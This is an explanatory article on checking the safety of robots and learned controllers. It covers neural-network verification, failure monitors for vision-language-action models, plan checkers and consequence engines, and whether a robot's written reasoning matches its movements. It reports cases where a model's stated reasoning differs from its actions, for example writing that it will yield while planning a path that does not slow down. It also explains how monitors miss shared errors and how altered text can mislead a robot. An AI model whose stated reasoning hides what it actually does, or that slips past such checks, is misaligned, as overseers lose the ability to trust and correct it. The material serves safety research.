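Each rule is sensible alone. But if someone steps in front of the robot while the door is closing on it, both rules apply, and they require it both to stop and not to stop. The check returns this situation as a counterexample, and the programmer then has to decide which rule takes priority.

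Rules can also fail to settle. If one rule makes a robot go whenever it is waiting and another makes it wait whenever it isn't, the robot switches back and forth forever. Qu and Veres call a set of rules stable if applying them from every starting state eventually leads to a state that they no longer change.

Uncertain perceptions make the check harder, because the robot has to consider every possible combination of true and false perceptions. Qu and Veres store sets of combinations compactly in a binary decision diagram, so the checker doesn't have to go through them one at a time. They leave resolving inconsistencies to other methods, such as collecting more sensor data.

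A consistency check can expose a false belief only if the robot also holds a belief or a rule that conflicts with it. The rescue robot with stuck wheels would pass the check, because nothing it has stored conflicts with having searched nine squares and found nobody. If it also measured how far its wheels had turned, and had a rule that it can't change squares unless its wheels turn, the check would find a contradiction at the first move.

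## How are robots with learned controllers checked?

Qu and Veres could check a robot's rules for contradictions because a programmer had written them down. A neural network contains no such rules. Its designers choose a layout, and a training program then adjusts thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs match a set of examples or earn a high score. Like the tree-felling controller, the trained network does no explicit reasoning, but the tree-felling controller has only three states, and a reader can see what each one is for. No single weight in a network means "the tree is standing" or "stop if someone is in the way", so an analyst has to work out the robot's behaviour from the network's arithmetic.

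### Following ranges through a network

Suppose a tiny network sets how far a robot keeps from people. Its input x, between 0 and 1, measures how crowded the corridor is, and its output y is a distance in metres:

h = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = 3 − h

The specification is that y is always above 1.5. Testing x = 0, ½ and 1 gives distances of 3, 3 and 2 metres, but doesn't check the values in between. An analyst can instead pass the whole range of inputs through the network one step at a time, which is called bound propagation. Since x is between 0 and 1, 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1. Replacing negative values with 0 leaves h between 0 and 1, so y is between 2 and 3, and the specification holds for every input.

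The ranges become too loose when a network has more parts. Suppose it has two hidden values:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)

y = 3 − h₁ − h₂

Each hidden value is between 0 and 1, so the ranges show only that y is between 1 and 3, which isn't enough. But y never falls below 2, because h₁ is positive only when x is above ½ and h₂ only when x is below ½, so they are never both positive. Treating the two ranges separately leaves this out. In a larger network, each layer's ranges are calculated from the loose ranges of the layer before, and become looser still.

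One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x is at most ½, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at least 2. If x is at least ½, the same holds with h₁ and h₂ swapped. This proves the requirement with two calculations instead of one, but the number of cases can grow quickly. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 cases, and halving each range again gives 1,024. An analyst can also split on whether each hidden value is zero or positive, but 300 hidden values have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits only the cases whose bounds are still too loose.

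Another remedy is to bound each value with straight lines instead of a plain range. For every x between 0 and 1, h₁ is at most x and h₂ is at most 1 − x. Their sum is therefore at most 1, so y is at least 2, without any splitting. The lines aren't exact, though. At x = ½, h₁ is 0 but the line allows it to be ½, and such errors build up over many layers. The leading tools combine lines with splitting.

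### The aircraft networks

The standard test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that keeps pilotless aircraft from colliding. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), it regularly gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up its advice in tables of over 2 GB, too large for older aircraft computers. Engineers proposed replacing the tables with 45 small networks that take up about 3 MB and give approximately the same advice.

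Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden values and five outputs, and the lowest output determines the advice. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires the network to advise a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, so there are 186 checks to run. Early verifiers took between seconds and days per check, and some checks never finished.

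Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now answered all 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved 139 of the properties and found inputs that violate the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses straight-line bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139, which gives some idea of how much splitting helps.

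The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Engineers can now run it from MATLAB, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates this on the aircraft networks. Questions about images are harder. Of 60 questions chosen to be difficult for image classifiers, it answered 38, and no other tool did better.

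Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. When tools give conflicting answers, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies an input that demonstrates it. If a tool wrongly reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the mistake can therefore go unnoticed, except on a few test questions with known answers. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like tools to produce proofs that others can check, as KeYmaera X does. They also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run on rounded numbers, so an output very close to a limit could fall on the wrong side of it.

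### One piece of advice or a whole flight

Most of these properties concern a single output, but a collision depends on many outputs in a row. For example, an analyst might prove that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead. The network could still advise a strong left turn, then a strong right turn, then left again. Each output would satisfy the property, but the aircraft would fly more or less straight into the other one.

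*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) distinguishes open-loop verification, which checks only a network's outputs, from closed-loop verification, which checks the network together with the machine it controls. In a closed loop, the network's advice changes the aircraft's position, and the new position becomes part of the next input. The analyst must follow this cycle throughout the encounter, and the bounds can loosen at every step.

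Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, observe that most work on these networks was open-loop, even though the system exists to prevent collisions. They divided the possible states of the two aircraft into a finite number of cells and worked backwards from collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and perfectly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. These assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, but they strengthen the finding that the networks are unsafe, because sensor or pilot error can't explain the collisions. The networks imitate an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that the ACAS Xu tables are unsafe.

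A proof about motion can sometimes turn the closed-loop question back into an open-loop one. In the collision proofs for ground robots, a robot that accelerates only when the gap is larger than D stays safe indefinitely. If a network controls such a robot, the analyst only has to show that, at any speed, the network never commands acceleration when the gap is D or less. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) develops this approach and applies it to collision-avoidance networks for aircraft in level flight. It reports unsafe advice in several of them, found after about four to five and a half hours of computing for each.

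### Which pixels make a person?

An analyst can describe an encounter between aircraft with ranges for five numbers, but no number in a camera image means "there is a person ahead". One image classifier in the 2026 competition takes 150,528 input numbers, and nobody knows how to write a formula over them that is true exactly when the image shows a person. Another network that recognises people could serve as the definition, but someone would then have to specify what that network should do.

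Researchers usually settle for a weaker property called local robustness. They take one correctly labelled photograph and require the network to give the same label to every image that differs from it only slightly, for example by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel. This covers a little camera noise, but not the same person in another coat or one step further to the left. One set of questions in the competition allows the camera to move, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

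Another approach replaces the camera with a second network. In one competition benchmark, an image generator takes the distance to a vehicle, plus four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a matching picture. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture. The analyst can require the estimate to be close to the input distance, without describing the requirement in terms of pixels. The benchmark asked whether such requirements held in 21 cases. The best tools answered 20, proving that the requirement held in 8 and finding violations in 12. Researchers have combined a generator with a controller in the same way for an aircraft that taxis by camera.

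Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a vehicle with the low sun behind it, the proof doesn't apply to real images of that scene. The environment assumption is that real images look like generated ones. This is hard to check for the same reason that "there is a person ahead" is hard to write down.

### Robots that take instructions in words

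Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains how an open-source one called π0.5 works. The model receives images, the robot's position and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the plate". It converts these into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers adapted from a model of images and text. It then outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and runs the model again.

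These models learn mainly from recorded demonstrations. Bhardwaj and colleagues experimented with a version of π0.5 trained further on 5,000 recordings, 500 for each of ten tasks. The models often fail. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured success rates of 53.6 per cent for OpenVLA and 80.4 per cent for π0 on a set of long simulated household tasks.

Vision-language-action models typically have billions of weights, too many for current network verifiers. The competition includes two image networks of the same general type, but their designers shrank them to about 70,000 weights to make verification possible. Even with a fast enough verifier, the analyst would need a specification over pixels. Engineers therefore treat the model as untrusted and check its outputs.

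Some robots also have a language-model planner, which turns a request into a list of named actions such as "go to the hall" and "inspect the sensor". Other software then carries out each action.

### A simple controller in reserve

A robot can switch from its learned controller to a simple, verified one when it gets close to danger, as in Simplex and SOTER.

Switching from the learned controller to the simple one guarantees safety only if engineers have proved that the simple controller keeps the robot safe when it takes over in any state within a known set. The switch must also happen while the robot is still in that set, and the sensors must correctly detect whether it is.

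A wheeled robot can brake as a fallback, and the collision proofs show how much room that takes. A robot arm often has no equivalent. If it freezes while pouring boiling water, the water keeps pouring. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a retreat instead. In simulation, the gripper keeps hold of whatever it has while the arm moves back towards where it began its last accepted chunk, in a limited number of small steps. After three rejected chunks in a row, the robot stops. These limits prevent large sudden movements, but they don't guarantee that the way back is clear.

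### Checking a plan against rules

A language-model planner is easier to check than a vision-language-action model because its output is a list of named actions, which a program can compare with rules in temporal logic. RoboGuard, for example, derives safety rules for the robot's surroundings and checks the planned actions against them.

*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in such checks. Suppose a robot must never enter a construction area, and its plan is "go to the hall". The check accepts the plan because it doesn't mention the construction area. But the navigation software takes the shortest route, which goes through that area.

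Their program, GARV, also uses a map of the rooms and their connections, and an "action contract" that lists every route each action might produce. It searches every reachable combination of the robot's location, its current action and the memory needed to check the rule, such as whether the robot has already passed a checkpoint. This is model checking applied to a single plan, and the search is small. With 100 rooms, five actions and a rule that needs two memory states, there are at most 100 × 2 × 6 = 1,200 combinations.

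GARV certifies the plan only if none of the routes the navigation software might choose breaks the rule. Otherwise, it returns a route that breaks the rule. GARV has to consider all of these routes because the software might choose an unsafe one even when a safe one exists. If the software accepts instructions about which way to go, GARV can also look for the most efficient safe route.

Das and colleagues first tried GARV on 28 cases that they had designed themselves. It exposed all 12 hidden hazards and gave the right answer in the other 16 cases. They then ran 14 cases with a real language-model planner and RoboGuard:

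| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| RoboGuard accepted a plan whose route was unsafe | 2 |
| RoboGuard rejected an unsafe plan | 2 |
| RoboGuard accepted a safe plan | 5 |
| The programs failed to work together, so there was no verdict | 5 |

No physical robot moved in any of these experiments. The researchers built each of the 12 cases around a hazard of the kind GARV checks for, so the 12 out of 12 result isn't a detection rate for everyday plans.

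The better evidence for GARV is a theorem that a certified plan never breaks the rule, provided that the contract includes every route an action can produce and the monitor recognises every violation. Like the other proofs, this one depends on a model and a specification, here the map and a rule that RoboGuard uses a language model to write. The guarantee also assumes that the robot follows the route. If a learned controller steers the robot off the route, the contract no longer describes what the robot does.

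### Monitors that predict failure

Researchers train another network to recognise hazards that nobody has a formula for, such as a cup about to slip or a knife getting too close to someone's hand. This monitor comes with no guarantee like SOTER's or GARV's. Researchers can only measure how often it is right on a particular set of runs.

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks each action chunk before the robot carries it out. Its monitor takes the images, the instruction, the robot's position and the proposed chunk, and estimates whether the chunk is good. If the monitor rejects the chunk, the vision-language-action model produces another, up to a limited number of times. In tests on simulated tasks, the monitor let through 2 per cent of bad chunks. Its published accuracy (95.4 per cent) and F1 score (0.83, a measure that combines misses and false alarms) imply that it also rejected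 about one good chunk in 20, if the F1 score refers to the bad chunks.

Each check took 184 milliseconds. The robot's success rate rose from 30.8 to 37.6 per cent, so it still failed most of its tasks. A monitor can't supply a good chunk when it rejects a bad one. The labels for bad chunks came largely from another network's estimate of how well the task was going, with a penalty for chunks shortly before a collision or a drop. The 2 per cent therefore measures agreement with those labels, which isn't quite the same as the share of dangerous movements that got through.

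Bhardwaj and colleagues use numbers that the vision-language-action model has already computed. From 300 successful demonstrations, they fitted a simple weighted sum of the model's internal values that estimates how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The monitor compares this estimate r with what is normal at time t, where μ is the average length of a successful run:

score = r − (1 − t/μ)

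If a task normally takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10. If the estimate of what remains is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score is above its threshold. This method needs almost no extra computing and no examples of failure. But the monitor may raise an alarm when a robot is just working slowly and carefully, and it may fail to detect that a robot has knocked over a glass if the robot carries on at the normal pace.

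Given one failed run and one successful run, the monitor correctly scored the failed one higher about 79 per cent of the time in simulation and 78 per cent on real robots, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model's internal values therefore carry information about progress, but only statistically, whereas Kaelbling and Rosenschein's definition requires the information to be true every time.

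Liu and colleagues combine two scores, and an alarm sounds if either is too high. The first estimates from the current image whether the run is failing. The second estimates the risk in the situation predicted to follow the proposed chunk of actions, so it can warn of a failure before anything looks wrong.

With OpenVLA, the monitor detected about 81 per cent of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 27 per cent of successful ones. With π0, the figures were about 78 and 4.5 per cent. These rates can be worked out from two other reported measures and the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without a false alarm. On average, the first alarm came 33 per cent of the way through a failed run with OpenVLA and 40 per cent with π0, counting missed failures as 100 per cent.

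How useful an alarm is also depends on how often the robot fails. The table shows what these rates mean for 1,000 runs, with an imaginary robot in the last column that fails only once in 100 runs and has the same monitor as π0:

| In 1,000 runs | OpenVLA | π0 | Robot that fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 377 | 152 | 8 |
| Failures missed | 87 | 44 | 2 |
| False alarms | 146 | 36 | 45 |

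About four in five alarms are real with π0, but about five in six are false with the more reliable robot, so the people in charge of it may start to ignore its alarms.

A robot can also fail at a task without causing harm, or hit someone while completing it. Shan and colleagues therefore trained their monitor on recorded physical events such as collisions and dropped objects. The monitor uses a video model to predict what a chunk of actions will lead to, then scores the risk in 32 milliseconds. In simulation, it reduced the share of runs with a hazardous event from 27.0 to 10.8 per cent without lowering the success rate. In 60 deliberately dangerous trials on a real arm, the number of hazardous events fell from 43 to 6.

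A correct warning can still come too late to be useful. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested three general-purpose models that process images and text on 34,912 recorded moments from robots driving among people and obstacles. They classified warnings as actionable, too early, too late or missed. Qwen was the best overall at classifying situations as safe or unsafe, but it was often worse than InternVL at giving early warnings.

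Detection rates can also fall when the robot gets a new task. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained several existing monitors on three tasks and tested them on three others. When trained on all six tasks, a monitor that flags unusual camera images ranked failed runs above successful ones 87 per cent of the time. On unfamiliar tasks this fell to 66 per cent, probably because a new task looks unusual even when it is going well. Another monitor, trained on examples of both failure and success, fell only from 93 to 90 per cent. An engineer can't tell in advance how much a monitor's performance will fall, so it needs to be tested again on each new task.

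## Can a robot be relied on to check its own actions?

Engineers attach external failure monitors to a robot. A robot can also check itself by predicting what each possible action would lead to and ruling out those that would hurt someone. The coffee robot used the same projection to find out whether it could bring Ann her coffee, but here the robot looks for harm.

### A robot that simulates its options

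Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small robot a consequence engine, a program that simulates each action the robot could take next and scores the danger to everyone nearby. In their introductory example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and a robot has four possible actions. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole:

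| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | the robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the person falls in |

The robot then applies a rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, because a bump is less dangerous for the person than a fall.

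The rule has a small gap. If two actions would both save the person but one would also send the robot into the hole, the rule allows either, because it stops once it has found the best actions for the person.

Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in their experiments. Robot A had the consequence engine. Other e-pucks, standing in for humans, drove straight ahead, turned away from obstacles and couldn't detect the hole, a virtual square 60 cm wide. A tracking system gave robot A the positions of all the robots. The engine ran on a laptop, with a simulator about 600 times faster than real time, so every half second it could simulate the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves.

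When robot A was alone, it always avoided the hole. When one stand-in was heading for the hole, robot A intercepted it in every run, and the stand-in turned away. Winfield and colleagues don't give the number of runs for either trial. They ran the third trial 33 times, with two stand-ins at equal distances from the hole. Robot A saved at least one stand-in in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. By those percentages, it saved both in 3 runs, only one in 16 and neither in 14.

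Robot A failed so often because its engine did not prioritize either stand-in over the other. It tried to rescue both and sometimes reached neither in time. In his blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) describes one such run as having "really great dithering". The successes were partly luck, because the e-pucks never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment. Sometimes the engine detected danger to one of them first, and robot A set off to rescue it.

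A robot that picked one stand-in at random and ignored the other would have faced nearly the same task as in the second trial, where robot A never failed. That crude, fixed rule would therefore probably have saved at least one stand-in more often than an engine that reconsidered every option twice a second.

### Verifying the engine

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine in Java to check it with AJPF, the model checker that runs an agent's actual code. Their results therefore apply to the Java version, not to the program that controlled the e-pucks. The new engine selects the actions with the lowest score for danger to humans and then, among those, the ones with the lowest score for danger to the robot, which closes the gap in the original rule.

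Dennis and colleagues first tested it in a simulated 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two humans start along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. Using AJPF, they verified that the robot always reaches its goal, and that if the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human never falls in. But when they exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, they found that the second human falls into the hole about 72 per cent of the time.

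These results are consistent. At the start, nobody is in danger yet, so the robot moves to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. The hole is then between the robot and the second human, so the robot has no safe path when the danger arises. The verified property doesn't cover this case, although the robot's own first move caused it. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine looks only one action ahead, so it can't rule out a move because every later option would be bad. (The 72 per cent is not an estimate for the e-pucks, which moved very differently.)

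They then checked the engine without any world around it. A test program offered it four abstract actions and attached to each a random selection of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in, the human is in a collision, or the robot is. Each outcome may be present or absent, so an action can have 2⁴ = 16 different selections. Four actions together have 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations, and AJPF explored them all. Two of the properties it verified are:

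- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will send the human into the hole, it predicts the same for every other action.
- If it selects an action that it predicts will send the robot into the hole, then it predicts that every other action will also send the robot in, or will send the human in or involve the human in a collision.

The check shows that the engine follows the intended priorities given its predictions, but not that the predictions are true. In the e-puck experiments, blocking a stand-in's path kept it out of the hole because the experimenters had programmed it to turn away from obstacles. A person reading a phone might step over the robot and carry on into the hole. The experimenters had also built the hole into the simulation in advance, so robot A couldn't have reacted to a new one. Winfield says in Elektor, an electronics magazine, that the method works provided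 the robot senses the world well enough and its internal model accurately reflects what it senses.

The check doesn't show that the priorities are right, either. An engine with the second property will let the robot destroy itself to spare someone a gentle bump, and Dennis and colleagues note that their language can't yet express exceptions to the order. When an action affects several people, the engine adds up their scores to minimise the number of people harmed. With the scores in the table, three bumps make 12 and one fall makes 10, so the engine would let one person fall into the hole rather than bump into three. The 65,536 combinations don't include this case, because each outcome can occur only once per action.

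A robot can also run a model checker on its own plans while it works. *Verification-driven design and programming of autonomous robots* (Izzo, 2017) describes an agent whose program translates automatically into a probabilistic model. The programmer supplies the probabilities, such as how likely a sensor is to report something and how soon. When several plans fit the situation, the robot can calculate each plan's chance of success and use the results to choose between them. Izzo illustrates his methods with a simulated boat that finds and disposes of sea mines. A model checker covers every outcome in the model, whereas the consequence engine simulates one run for each action. But wrong probabilities can lead the boat to choose badly, as they did the robot that relied too much on its path sensor.

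### When the check repeats the mistake

How much a check helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose that a planner chooses an unsafe action in 1 per cent of cases and that a checker misses 5 per cent of these. If the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the planner's, the proportion of unsafe actions that get through is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 0.05 per cent. Now suppose that half of the unsafe choices come from a false model of the world, such as a map that omits the hole, and that the checker uses the same map. It misses all of those and 5 per cent of the rest:

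0.005 + 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00525

or 0.525 per cent, more than ten times as many. Improving the checker hardly helps, because even one that catches every other mistake still leaves 0.5 per cent.

In general, if the planner chooses unsafely with probability u, a fraction s of those choices come from a shared error, and the checker misses a fraction m of the others, the proportion that gets through is u(s + (1 − s)m). With the same planner and checker as before:

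| Unsafe choices that come from a shared error | Unsafe actions per 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| none | 50 |
| 1% | about 60 |
| 10% | 145 |
| 50% | 525 |

A shared error in only a tenth of the unsafe choices nearly triples the number that get past the checker. The error is also easy to overlook in testing. If engineers measure the checker's miss rate in a simulator that uses the same map, a robot that drives across the hole missing from the map seems to have driven safely, so they don't count it as a miss.

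An outside check can have this problem too. The collision monitor described earlier would let a robot accelerate into a glass door because it used the same laser scanner as the controller. A robot can reduce the problem in its own checks by using information that its planner didn't use, such as readings from another kind of sensor. Execution monitoring also uses such information, but only after the robot has acted.

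### Robots that write before they act

Some vision-language-action models write a few sentences, called a chain of thought, before they produce movements. A robot arm's chain of thought might describe where the stove is and end with "Turn the knob on the stove." If the text shows what the robot is about to do and why, a person or a program could check it before the robot moves.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrives at its action. Written reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, a model might drive better after training on written explanations but not use the explanation it has just produced when choosing its action.

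It is hard to test directly whether text is faithful, so researchers usually test something simpler, either whether the movements match the text or whether changing the text changes the movements.

### Do the movements match the text?

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training a robot arm's model to write a plan, what it had done so far and what it had to do next. On familiar tasks, one version wrote correct plans 100 per cent of the time, and most of its failures came from the arm's movements. For instance, the model might write that it needs to pick up the soup, but the arm would grasp the cream cheese instead.

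The researchers therefore added a check. The model produces ten candidate sequences of movements for the next step of the plan, and a simulator predicts how each will end. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can process images, then compares the predicted final image with the written step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. With this check, the robot succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks. When they changed the background and camera angle, it succeeded only 45 per cent of the time, still well ahead of the alternatives.

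All of this took place in simulation, and the check made its predictions with copies of the simulator the robot worked in. Its model of the world was therefore essentially perfect, so the experiment couldn't reveal errors that an inaccurate model would cause. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings. Wu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact between gripper and object, or scenes where something blocks the view. Their check only compares movements with the plan, so if the plan is wrong, it selects movements that carry out the wrong plan.

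The driving model of Foutter and colleagues describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then outputs a path for the car. The researchers used another model, Gemini, to judge whether these parts were consistent with one another, after confirming that its judgements mostly agreed with those of human annotators. All the parts were consistent in only 27.7 per cent of about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany. Further training for accurate paths raised this to 43.4 per cent. Also rewarding consistency raised it to 61.4 per cent, while the average error in the path grew slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

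Foutter and colleagues also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. Based on the percentages they report, their model's text responded properly to the hazard in 12 scenes and its planned path did so in 21. The two responded together, with the text giving the hazard as the reason for the manoeuvre, in only 5 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5, a leading driving model, managed this in about 3, so the reported 1.6-fold improvement is a difference of about two scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but then planned a path that steered without slowing down.

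Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, measured the fingers of a simulated robot arm controlled by DeepThinkVLA, which writes new text before every ten steps of movement. 81 per cent of the texts included an intention to grasp or release something. The fingers then moved as stated in 9.0 per cent of these cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent, and moved no more than 2 mm in the other 76.1 per cent.

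Many of the cases without movement may be harmless, because an arm about to grasp a cup may spend the next ten steps reaching for it. Movements opposite to the stated action are harder to dismiss. When the stated action was a release, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened.

### Does changing the text change the action?

Karnik and colleagues also replaced DeepThinkVLA's text and reran the same 100 simulated episodes. The robot succeeded in 86 per cent of them with its own text, 89 per cent with correct text, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no text at all. When they reversed the stated actions, for example changing "grasp" to "release", it also succeeded in 91 per cent. None of these differences is statistically significant, but with 100 episodes the experiment could have missed a true effect of up to about 10 percentage points.

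Editing the text changed the gripper's commands in 19 to 27 per cent of the action chunks concerned, but the changes had no clear relation to what the new text meant.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, also tested DeepThinkVLA and found a much larger effect. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, in the model's text or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes of each kind:

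| Instruction | Model's text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 97.3% |
| correct | wrong objects | 76.5% |
| wrong objects | written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| wrong objects | correct | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot receives the same wrong instruction, and correct text raises its success rate by 47.8 points. The improvement appeared in all ten tasks. Trinh and colleagues had expected correct text to bring the success rate to within 5 to 15 points of the original, but a gap of 38 points remained.

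The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. All ten tasks in the table use the same scene, so the robot can't tell from the camera image whether to turn on the stove or move a bowl, and has to get the goal from words. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene gives away more of the goal, wrong object names in the text reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. With 100 episodes, Karnik and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small. Their robot also always had the correct instruction, so it could succeed without using its text.

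The evidence about driving is mixed too. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate program, TRUST, to predict whether a driving model's text will be correct, using the camera images and the first part of the text. If the text seems likely to be wrong, TRUST steers the model towards better words. With Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct texts from 76 to 90 per cent, as judged by another AI model. On 300 difficult clips, it cut the number of collisions from 46 to 32.

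Karnik and colleagues chose those clips because the unsteered model had strayed far from the recorded drive on them. Repeating a model's worst runs is likely to produce some improvement. That probably doesn't explain all of the improvement here, because a simpler method, which picked the best of four complete texts, had the same advantage and didn't reduce collisions. But on the other 588 clips, collisions rose from 98 to 104 with TRUST. That increase could easily be chance, and the reduction in collisions over all 888 clips was not statistically significant.

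With DeepThinkVLA, TRUST made the text more accurate but had no effect on task success. The share of correct claims about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69 to 90 per cent, while the robot completed about 78 per cent of its tasks with TRUST and 79 per cent without it.

In a test in *CausalDriveBench* (2026), Alpamayo's planned path stayed the same when its text was replaced with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres. The test used only one scene, so it shows that the text can have no effect on the path, but not how often this happens.

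Researchers have also compared models that write text with models that don't. Song and colleagues found that driving models could plan well without writing anything, and suggested that the text is a by-product. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that this comparison can't show whether a particular model's path depends on what it has written, and edits the text instead. *Fast ECoT* (2025) uses a third method, making a robot arm's model act after only part of its reasoning. Even with no reasoning, the model chose an action close to the one it chose after the full text, probably because its designers adapted it from OpenVLA, which acts without writing.

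### What a checker can do with the text

Written reasoning is useful even if it doesn't reflect how the robot actually chose its actions. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, models that wrote plans handled reworded instructions and new combinations of tasks better than a model that didn't. People can also use the text to correct a robot. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting the text according to human feedback raised a robot's success on its hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent.

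An outside checker can also compare the text with the camera images, safety rules and the predicted result of the movements. A mismatch is a useful warning whatever its cause. If a car's text calls for yielding but its planned path doesn't include slowing down, either the text or the path is wrong, and a monitor can make the car brake before anyone works out which.

A match between a robot's text and its movements is much weaker evidence. Foutter and colleagues prove that if a model computes its action through its text, every part of its output must fit together. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model could write consistent text and still compute its action without using it. So even if text and movements have agreed in a thousand runs, an analyst can't assume they will agree in the next one.

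Text that can correct a robot can also mislead it. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, wrong object names in the text lowered the robot's success rate by 20.8 points, even though its instruction was correct. Someone who gained access to the software after the text was written but before the robot moved could cause the same damage without touching the robot, its camera or its instructions.

Shared errors are a problem here too, because the same network produces the text and the movements from the same images. If the network misses a cyclist, the text won't mention the cyclist and the path won't avoid them, so a program that compares the two will find no conflict. TRUST is a separate model, but it receives the same images, so it can't see a cyclist hidden by glare either. To catch that error, a checker needs another source of information, such as radar.

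## How much can testing show, and what do regulators require?

A test drive can reveal a danger that a car's planner misses and its written reasoning leaves out, such as a cyclist hidden by glare. But a robot that rarely fails has to run for a very long time before a clean record is good evidence that it is safe.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the chance of another. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

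(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. The delivery robot passed through the door 200 times without failing, so the bound is 1.5 per cent. That isn't very reassuring, since a robot that fails on average once in 100 passages has a 13 per cent chance of completing 200 without a failure.

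Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher, it would have to drive

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

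If a single death occurs, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet whose true death rate is 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers needs over 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference.

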